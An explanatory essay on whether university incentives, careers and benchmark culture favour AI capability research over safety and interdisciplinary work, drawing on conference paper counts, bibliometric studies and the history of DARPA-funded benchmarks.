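# Why university AI research rewards capability gains, and what that does to interdisciplinary safety work

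## The argument and the terms it uses

Universities, companies and a smaller number of non-profit institutes do research on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this research aims to make AI systems more capable. Some of it aims to keep those systems from causing harm, and critics say that universities give this safety work too little credit. Credit here means publications, citations, jobs, grants and prestige, which together form the reward system of academic science.

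The criticism consists of three claims: that universities reward capability gains over safety, that competition discourages researchers from collaborating, and that the field needs a different idea of what counts as progress. Different people have made these claims, and one could accept any of them and reject the other two.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the usual incentives in AI research, novelty and rapid publication, lead researchers to undervalue rare but extreme failures because they earn credit for average performance. The problem stems from a difference in what researchers have to prove. A capability researcher has to show that a system can do something, for which a good test score is usually enough, while a safety researcher has to show that a system will not do something, even when an attacker is trying to make it. If a system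 succeeds in 99.9% of cases, the capability researcher has an excellent result, but the safety researcher still has to explain the other 0.1%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) connects the problem to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 argument in economics that when people have several tasks and only some are easy to measure, rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. Navaie is writing about mainstream AI research as a whole, though, so applying his argument to universities still requires evidence about who gets published, hired and promoted there.

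Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal who has helped to run the field's largest conferences, is a well-known advocate of the claim about competition. Around 2020, his *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* described a field in which students had become more protective of their ideas and hurried to publish them, for fear that someone elsewhere was working on the same thing. They feared losing priority, the credit for being first to publish a result. Bengio wanted researchers to submit to a fast journal, from which conferences would then choose papers to present. One advantage, he thought, was that machine-learning researchers could work more easily with colleagues in disciplines where journals count and conferences do not. He was concerned about the quality of the science and the strain on students, and did not mention safety. Researchers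 can also guard an idea from rivals and still write the paper with five co-authors, so secrecy and a lack of collaboration need separate evidence.

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) object to the dominance of benchmarks in measuring progress. A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a fixed score that researchers use to compare AI systems. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks worked well when the question was whether machines could behave intelligently, because the answers, such as whether a photograph contains a bird, don't depend on who is judging. Whether a system is safe or in line with human values depends on standards that people have to settle by argument. Nobody has yet established that high scores on safety benchmarks correlate with real safety in the way that capability scores came to correlate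 with real capability.

Other writers would redefine progress differently. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) proposes treating the idea, rather than a marginal leaderboard gain, as the unit of scientific value. Navaie wants major safety claims to survive independent teams' attempts to break them. These proposals would reward different papers, since an original idea with a small, well-chosen experiment would do well by the first standard but could fail badly by the second.

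Lotfi and colleagues come nearest to making the whole argument. They argue against using benchmarks as the main measure of progress. They also hold that benchmark culture determines which research gets published and funded, and that it pushes philosophy, political science and the social sciences to the edge of the field. They do not argue that competition keeps researchers from working together. They report some evidence against a strong version of the claim about rewards. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, lists safety among its topics, and award committees at NeurIPS and ICLR have honoured alignment and safety papers.

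### Capability research, safety research and work that is both

Capability research is work meant mainly to make AI systems do more, or do it better, faster or more cheaply. A standard example is the neural network that a University of Toronto group trained in 2012 to label photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. It made far fewer mistakes than its rivals, and other groups soon adopted the method.

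Safety research is work whose main aim is to prevent AI systems from causing harm. In red-teaming, for instance, researchers attack a system to find inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developers can fix the weakness. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the technical problems into four: making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Most people use "alignment" to mean the steering problem, which is making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

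People disagree about how far safety extends. Navaie uses the word for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including organisational rules and government standards, with alignment as its technical core. Roytburg and Miller (2025) use it more narrowly in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They describe safety researchers as worried about losing control of powerful systems, and a separate community of ethics researchers as working on bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. Over 80% of the collaborations they measured were within one of these two communities. The definition greatly affects any count of safety papers, because papers on safety alone make up less than half of the combined safety and ethics total in their sample.

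Interdisciplinary safety work is safety research that needs methods from fields outside computer science, such as law, philosophy, psychology or political science. Lotfi and colleagues describe a 2025 paper in which Fisher and others drew on philosophy, political science and sociology to argue that an AI system cannot be politically neutral, because what looks neutral from one position looks biased from another. The paper counts as safety work if political bias is a harm, which someone using the narrower definition might dispute.

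Some research counts as both safety and capability work, and training on human feedback is the most familiar example. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. The language model learns to refuse requests for help with a crime if raters prefer refusals, and to follow instructions closely if they prefer answers that do. The same procedure makes the model safer and also more useful, which makes it easier to sell.

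The checklist in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, so much of what human feedback achieves would count as capability rather than safety. For work that affects both, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) (the "x" stands for "existential") proposes that safety researchers report both effects and try to improve the ratio between them. Researchers could also train systems on lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of preferences about particular tasks, since training on lasting values should add less to general capability.

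The ratio is a reasonable idea, but using it requires measuring both safety and capability, and measures of safety are weaker. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as safety progress. Whether this applies to training with human feedback is hard to settle, because the same training produces real gains in both.

### How a university career in AI works

A career in university AI research begins with a doctorate, which takes five or six years in the United States. A professor supervises the student and often pays the student's stipend out of research grants. The student's main task is to produce papers. In machine learning, the most valued papers appear at peer-reviewed conferences, mainly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and carry about as much weight as journal articles do in other sciences. Reviewers score each submission, and the organisers accept a minority. Researchers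 commonly send a rejected paper to the next conference, where new reviewers score it.

When Bengio described this routine, his group had a deadline roughly every two months, counting conferences in neighbouring fields. He estimated that students finished their doctorates with at least 50% more papers than students had 20 or 30 years earlier. Some students came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could carry out in that time.

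After the doctorate, some people spend a few years in a temporary research post and then apply for a faculty post, usually as an assistant professor. A committee of professors reads the applicants' publication lists and letters of recommendation and invites a few candidates to give a talk. The person hired has to build a research group, which requires grants from government agencies, foundations or companies. The funders' reviewers look at the applicant's earlier papers as well as the new plan. The tenure review comes after about six years. The department asks professors at other universities to assess the candidate's work, and the university then either grants tenure, which is a permanent post, or lets the candidate go.

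Papers matter at each of these stages, and a student who starts slowly has fewer to show at the next. A doctoral student who spends three years on a hard safety question with a lawyer therefore takes a risk that a classmate who publishes every six months avoids. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), students and postdocs working between neuroscience and AI listed their field's weaknesses, including separate, closed-off departments and the way grant reviewers and hiring committees evaluate contributions to ethics and safety. No measurement supports these complaints, but they come from the people whose choices the reward system is supposed to influence.

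They can also leave for industry. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, puts the average doctoral stipend in computer science at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

### Where the two kinds of research came from

Neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, came out of universities, and not only from computer science departments. Lotfi and colleagues trace backpropagation, the method for working out how each connection in a network should change to reduce an error, to a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, while working in the behavioural sciences and trying to forecast politics. NeurIPS began as a meeting place for neuroscientists, cognitive scientists, physicists and computer scientists. In the late 1990s most of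 the field moved to a rival technique, the support vector machine, which did better on the benchmarks of the time, while a few academics kept working on neural networks. The ImageNet result of 2012 brought the field back to them. Companies then took over the frontier. Google researchers introduced the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the first GPT model in 2018. According to Transformer, a university group could have afforded to build that model, since training a language model then took only a handful of graphics processors. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000 of them.

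Much early work on alignment began outside universities or at their margins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a university post, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. A few established academics took up the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, who published on the dangers of highly intelligent machines in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that most of their colleagues regarded the field as "very fringe". Dan Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had kept the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) out of a safety paper because most academics would not engage with it. The distrust was mutual. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post in favour of closer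 ties, says the early community built its own centres because it thought universities were not ready for the task. One reader replied that the need to publish pushes academics towards small problems they can finish quickly. Another forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, disputes this history. A commenter objected that the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a strong interest in AI risk, had done something like 70% of the work when weighted by value. That figure is a guess, and it depends heavily on whose work counts as safety. By late 2025, safety had become a very popular subject among students in ordinary computer science departments.

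### What would have to be true

Universities reward capability gains over safety only if conference reviewers, hiring committees, funders or tenure committees favor a capability paper over a safety paper of equal quality. A low number of safety papers would not show this, because few people may have tried to write them. If Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is right, safety results should also be harder to measure than capability results, and the people who give out the rewards should rely on what they can measure. The bias's effect on AI as a whole also depends on how much of the research still happens in universities.

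If competition is the obstacle to collaboration, researchers who face more of it should share and team up less, other things being equal. This effect should also be distinct from that of disciplinary borders. The World Economic Forum's *Designing AI for humanity* blames those borders, because scholars on the same campus publish in different journals, go to different conferences and use different vocabularies. If a computer scientist and a lawyer have never met, the fear of losing priority does not explain why they have not written a paper together. The argument about safety also requires that competition hurt safety work more than other research, or at least that it hurt interdisciplinary work.

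The case for redefining progress depends on whether present measures miss good safety work that another measure would catch. Reviewers and committees would have to be able to apply the new measure to thousands of papers, and it would have to be harder to game than a benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot identify the discoveries that benchmark culture has prevented. They compare themselves to conservation biologists, who protect many species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. This is a decent reason to keep some variety in how the field judges research, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. Anyone who claims that safety will lag until the field changes its measures must also show that more money, more people or stricter laws could not close the gap under the present ones.

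## How much university AI research is about capability, and how much about safety

Safety is still a small part of AI research, but it has grown fast from almost nothing. The most detailed evidence is a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class covers work on the most advanced models and on misalignment, while most research on bias, or on the reliability of ordinary models, falls into other classes. By this definition, 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, are about safety.

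| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Nearly all the growth came after 2022, and the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. The main conferences published hardly any safety research in 2020, but by 2026 about one accepted paper in twelve was about safety.

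The table can't show whether reviewers treat safety papers fairly, because it covers only accepted papers. Safety's share could have risen even if reviewers rejected safety papers at a higher rate than other papers, as long as enough were submitted.

The safety papers are concentrated in a few subjects.

| Subject | What researchers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model when it produces an answer | 657 |
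| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as its designers intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacks on a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers against misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check | 164 |
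| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching a model in use for bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact with each other | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are doing | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Laws, rules and institutions | 26 |
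| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

The four largest subjects make up 73% of the total, and a computer science group can work on any of them without help from another department. Policy and governance, where interdisciplinary safety work most obviously fits, accounts for about 1%, though scholars of law and politics mostly publish elsewhere.

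It is debatable whether all 657 interpretability papers belong on the list, because people look inside models for many reasons, including curiosity and the hope of making them work better. Without those papers, safety's share over the whole period would be 3.0% instead of 4.2%. The 457 papers on alignment training include work on training on human feedback, so some of them probably report capability gains too.

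The count also includes research from outside universities. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. A search of author affiliations and acknowledgements linked about 600 of the safety papers to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but it is clear enough that most of the growth has come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. This counts against the idea that ordinary AI researchers have no reason to take up safety.

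The classification also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

### The Georgetown estimates

An older set of figures comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024 by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to ETO, researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Staff at the Georgetown centre labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO then built a classifier to imitate their judgements and ran it on every English-language AI article in a very large database. The 2% is therefore a share of a much wider body of research than the papers at the main conferences.

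ETO's definition is also broad. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. But public policy research is less likely to count, even when it discusses safety, because it aims to change other people's incentives rather than the systems themselves. Papers that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are also less likely to count. The 2% figure therefore leaves out much interdisciplinary safety work by design.

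The centre's first attempt at a count had a similar limit. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by who cited whom and found eight safety-related clusters containing 15,197 papers. They took "AI safety" to mean mainly technical research, not legal, political or social research. Their largest cluster, of 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as stickers that make a computer mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014.

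ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later shifted the period forward by a year, to 2018 to 2023, and found about 45,000 safety articles. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety's share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too. Neither estimate covers 2024, when safety's share at the main conferences jumped, so the 2% figure is best read as historical.

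One result from Georgetown counts against the critics, because citations are part of the reward system and safety articles get more of them. In the first estimate, the average safety article had 33 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. In the second, it had 28 against 16. A few famous papers can raise averages like these considerably, though, and authors' locations matter too. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author average 48 citations and those with an Indian author 13. Some of the advantage could therefore come from where safety researchers work, and the citation counts don't prove that a hiring committee would prefer those researchers. Still, the counts are evidence against the claim that the field ignores safety papers.

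### Universities compared with companies

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, separate universities from companies, though only for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with an author from one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) or five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as papers on "safety and reliability", a broad category that includes policy research and covers AI products both before and after release.

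Safety papers make up 11.5% of generative AI papers from universities and 15.1% of those from companies, based on counts by Strauss and colleagues. They list 795 safety papers from universities and 383 from companies, and 6,104 and 2,157 papers under "all generative AI". The "all" row must exclude safety papers, because its figures add up to 8,261 and the total reaches 9,439 only after adding the 1,178 safety papers. The right denominators are therefore 6,899 for universities and 2,540 for companies. Dividing by the "all" row instead would overstate the shares as 13.0% and 17.8%. The correct shares fit the 12% and 16% that Strauss and colleagues report in a footnote after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

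So these companies published proportionally more safety research than these universities did. This is weak evidence for the critics' view, because companies choose what to publish. If a company keeps a capability result secret, the safety share of its published papers goes up without anyone doing more safety research. This probably happens. Strauss and colleagues describe companies keeping more of their findings internal, and they found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published papers between 2023 and 2024, which may have been deliberate. The comparison also covers only six universities, all leading American ones.

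Companies have the bigger lead in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22. The real gap is probably larger, because the data don't include the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

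The two groups also study different harms. The companies concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing of models, while universities do most of the research on ethics and bias. A keyword search found 53 university papers on misinformation and eight from companies, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. If companies did all the safety research, some of these subjects might get very little attention.

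In absolute numbers, universities publish a lot of safety research. By ETO's broad definition, seven of the ten organizations that published the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 were universities, and only two were companies. Carnegie Mellon published the most (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588). Universities can be the main source of safety papers even if safety is a small part of their AI research.

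### How the definition changes the share

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro to count safety papers in a wider set of venues. The count covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences: the main three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. By then they had overtaken papers on ethics subjects such as discrimination and privacy, which made up 6.0% of the 2025 total.

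The 6.4% is very close to the 6.1% that the classification of the main conferences gives for 2025. Both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, so their agreement adds less confidence than two independent counts would. Silva also tested the labels with a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all, but only 85% on whether that concern was one of the paper's main goals.

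Roytburg and Miller found a slightly smaller share of safety papers than Silva, despite using a broader definition that includes robustness and all research on explaining models. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for a list of keywords and had a language model check the matches. This left 2,874 papers on safety alone, or 2.8%, compared with Silva's 3.1% for the same years. The difference in coverage may explain the gap. Roytburg and Miller's total includes workshop papers but lacks NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, a year when safety research was growing quickly. A keyword search will also miss papers that describe their subject in unexpected words.

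The percentages are similar even though the researchers largely disagreed about which papers are safety papers. Silva matched 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. Of those that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27% were safety papers under Silva's definition. Silva classified another 31% as reliability and explanation, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Many of the disputed papers use safety terms in a different sense. "Conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to avoid actions for which it has little data, and a researcher might use it simply to get better results.

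The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, seems to contradict the story of rapid growth. At NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, "responsible AI" made up about 8% of papers in 2025, a share the report describes as flat since 2019. The report counts these papers using keywords for safety and security, fairness, privacy and transparency. Across six conferences, the number rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but the conferences also grew. Of the 2025 papers, 641 were about safety and security.

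If that's right, some of the boom in safety research comes from researchers changing subject. People who would once have worked on the reliability of image classifiers may now work on the alignment of language models, with little change in the total effort to prevent harm. But Silva's data give good reason to doubt the flat line. Safety and ethics together made up 10.6% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, not counting research on reliability. A keyword count that covers all of these subjects should be higher than 10.6%, so Stanford HAI's keywords probably miss many recent papers.

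The share is close to zero if safety means only the dangers that feature most in warnings about catastrophe. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk account for 28 papers over six years in Silva's data, and for 101 at the main conferences when 2026 is included. Someone who cares mainly about these dangers could reasonably say that the growth in safety research has not extended to them, at least in peer-reviewed conference papers.

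| Count | What counts as safety | Papers covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, four subjects only | Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities, biorisk | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 0.04% |
| ETO | Alignment, robustness, explainability, bias; little policy research | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Alignment, robustness, explainability | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2.8% |
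| Main-conference classification | Advanced models and misalignment | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2025 | 6.1% |
| Silva | Advanced models and misalignment | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| Stanford HAI | Safety, security, fairness, privacy, transparency | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, 2025 | About 8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, including policy | Generative AI papers from six universities, January 2020–March 2025 | 11.5% |

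The table's rows cover different years and papers and use different definitions, so they can't be compared to find how much the definition alone matters. They do show that any percentage needs to be given with its definition and dates.

### Who builds the leading models

The claim that universities produce the breakthroughs in AI capability is much weaker than the claim that most university AI papers are about capability, though critics of universities often treat the two as one. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and the other two came from elsewhere. Since 2014 Google has produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, have produced 26 each. Companies lead largely because they can pay for the computing power.

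Although companies build most AI models, universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies 11.5%. These figures exclude publications whose authors' affiliations are unknown.

A count of models misses some of what universities contribute to capability. The research group Epoch AI selects notable models by hand, based on whether they advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were highly cited, and doesn't try to list every model. If a university group invents a better training method and a company uses it to build a model, Epoch counts the model as the company's. Strauss and colleagues make a similar point about citations when they say that universities often establish the basic ideas that company labs then apply and refine.

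Universities also produce more of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers than any other sector, according to Stanford HAI, while the number from companies fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. The six must leave out papers that companies wrote with outside partners, because Google alone had seven papers in the 2024 list. Companies still contribute to the most influential research, so the fall in their count does not show that universities have taken back the lead.

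The claim about university papers is better supported, though none of these counts measures it directly. Suppose that universities wrote two thirds of the papers accepted by the main conferences in 2026, about their share of AI publications in general, and that they wrote all of the safety papers. Safety would then make up one in eight of their papers. Even with that generous assumption, the share is close to the 11.5% for the six universities, which is based on a much broader definition. On any definition in use, the large majority of university AI papers are not about safety.

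The rest also includes research on fairness and reliability, so not all of it is about capability. Even Silva's category for general machine learning contains mathematical theory, scientific applications and new datasets. A biologist's paper that uses a standard neural network to study proteins, for example, counts as an AI paper but doesn't make AI more capable. Capability research is very likely still the largest part of university AI research, and probably more than half, but nobody has published a separate count of it.

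The premise therefore holds only in a modest form. Universities publish far more AI research on other subjects, mostly capability, than on safety, though safety's small share is rising quickly. Companies now build nearly all the leading models, so a university that rewarded safety more would change what its own researchers work on but have little direct effect on the most capable systems.

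## Why capability gains are easier to publish than safety results

Suppose a doctoral student has an idea for a better image classifier, a program that names what a photograph shows. The student starts by choosing a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem, which specifies what the program must predict; a dataset in two portions; a scoring rule; and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an early benchmark, the problem is to read handwritten digits, and the score is the share the program reads correctly. The program learns from one portion of the dataset, the training data, and is tested on the other. Researchers usually have both portions on their own computers, so the method relies on what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls a promise to fit the program to the training data only.

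The student then adjusts the method until it beats the best published score, known as the state of the art. The paper shows the result in a table alongside rival methods, with the student's winning numbers in bold. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, reports that such scores gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a condition for acceptance at the leading venues, though a top score did not guarantee acceptance.

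The paper then goes to reviewers, who have a lot to read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, just under four per paper. A reviewer can take in a results table in a minute. Lotfi and colleagues believe that reviewers short of time give too much weight to signals they can check easily, such as benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the two works they cite are about biomedical research and research funding, not machine learning.

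A student who wants to show that a chatbot will not explain how to make a poison can try a thousand attacks and report that they all failed. But that result could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacks were weak. To tell which, a reviewer has to work out what attacks are missing, and that takes more time and expertise than reading a higher accuracy figure on a familiar dataset.

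Capability scores are less reliable than they look. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* cites studies in which the choice of test set affected which method won more than the methods themselves did. In others, changing the random numbers that start a training run changed the score by more than the reported improvement. Reviewers accept small gains partly because the field has agreed to accept them, and safety researchers mostly have no such agreement to rely on.

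A paper can get into a conference without outscoring existing methods. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and others introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second is trained to spot them. They said they weren't claiming to produce better images than existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues quote a reviewer who thought the paper might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. We know about this case because the paper succeeded, so it doesn't show how many similar papers reviewers rejected.

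New approaches also have to compete with methods that other people have spent years tuning. Researchers tried neural networks for translation as early as 1997, but older statistical methods dominated until about 2014, when computing power, data and training techniques were good enough for neural networks to compete. Safety researchers who need a new kind of test are at a similar disadvantage, because they have to defend the test as well as the result.

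### How funders made benchmarks central

AI research used to work differently. From the 1950s to the 1980s, its main American funder was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which gave large grants to a few trusted people and asked for little in return. It sent $2.2 million to MIT in 1963 alone. The leading researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle it. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grant holders gave talks. In the 1980s, companies and funders put their hopes in expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, but these disappointed and much of the money disappeared.

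Speech recognition was in an even worse position. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. When a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, wanted to support it again in 1985, he had a small budget and needed to show what the money bought. According to Koch and Peterson, his solution was to have research teams compete to transcribe recordings that were new to their programs. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. DARPA called this the Common Task Framework.

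Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on rules about language, and the company BBN entered a statistical one, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams joined. Counting correct words was a crude test that didn't measure meaning or idiom, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had failed to settle.

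The practice then spread to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision. Bell Labs researchers released MNIST in 1993, and a graduate student, David Aha, set up a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. Conferences began to run their own contests, and companies later paid for some of them. Benchmarks date from the late 1950s, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They had almost vanished in the 1970s, and DARPA gave researchers a financial reason to use them again.

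The field gained a lot from benchmarks. Funders could see what they were paying for, and newcomers could contribute without first joining one of the rival schools. Benchmarks could also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not have done so. Critics who say that benchmarks favour conventional work have to explain why a benchmark helped an unconventional method succeed in this case.

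Koch and Peterson think that benchmarks became more restrictive afterwards. They counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published between 1993 and 2018. From 2013, the number on deep learning rose sharply while the others stayed level, so the others shrank as a share of a growing field. They argue that if a career depends on top scores, the safest plan is to make small improvements to the current best method. They also attribute much of the change to computing power and company money. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that the rise of deep learning and the reliance on benchmarks reinforced each other. Deep learning won on accuracy, and because nobody could easily explain how its programs worked, reviewers had little besides accuracy to judge it by. The publication counts can't separate these causes from the fact that deep learning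 worked better.

Early machine-learning papers often contained a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Comparison tables, which don't show how much data each method used, have mostly replaced these graphs. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht objected to the field's changing standards when they accepted a NeurIPS award in 2017 for a 2007 paper. They recalled how strict the conference had once been about their mathematics and compared current deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop neural networks, replied that rejecting a working method because you can't yet explain it is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them elsewhere.

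This history does not show that scoring inherently works against safety. Koch and Peterson say that formal evaluations can reward both safety and accuracy, and they compare benchmarks to clinical trials, where researchers count side effects as well as cures. DARPA wanted programs that transcribed speech, so it rewarded accurate transcription. If the first funder had wanted programs that never made a dangerous mistake, the leaderboards might have ranked programs on that instead.

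### What authors say they value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what influential papers present as their strengths. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted which qualities each sentence treated as desirable. This produced more than 3,500 labelled sentences and 59 values.

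| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

These are the published figures. A preprint gave 87% for performance, which *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) and other works repeat.

Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention possible harms of the work, one mentioned them in passing and one discussed them. The 98 included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video. Two thirds of the 100 papers mentioned no societal need, and only 4% made a rigorous case that their work would meet one. Birhane and colleagues also noticed that authors used "progress" and "improvement" to mean only higher accuracy.

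When two readers labelled the same paper, they agreed only moderately about which values it contained, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much better on which values were most common overall, so the ranking is fairly safe, but the exact percentages might change with different readers. The sample is also old, ending in 2019. The main conferences published a combined total of nine safety papers that year, and NeurIPS now requires ethics review.

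Researchers can value both performance and safety highly. Among their examples of performance, Birhane and colleagues quote a sentence from a paper on "robust accuracy", which is accuracy when someone is tampering with the input. Many people would call that safety research, and the paper presented its result as an improved score, the form that researchers in the field like best.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger but shallower survey in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then built word lists to find the same values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. On test sentences, the lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Computer vision abstracts stressed performance, generalization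 and novelty. Abstracts on operating systems and computer architecture also stressed performance, along with efficiency, so the emphasis on performance is common across much of computer science, not just in AI.

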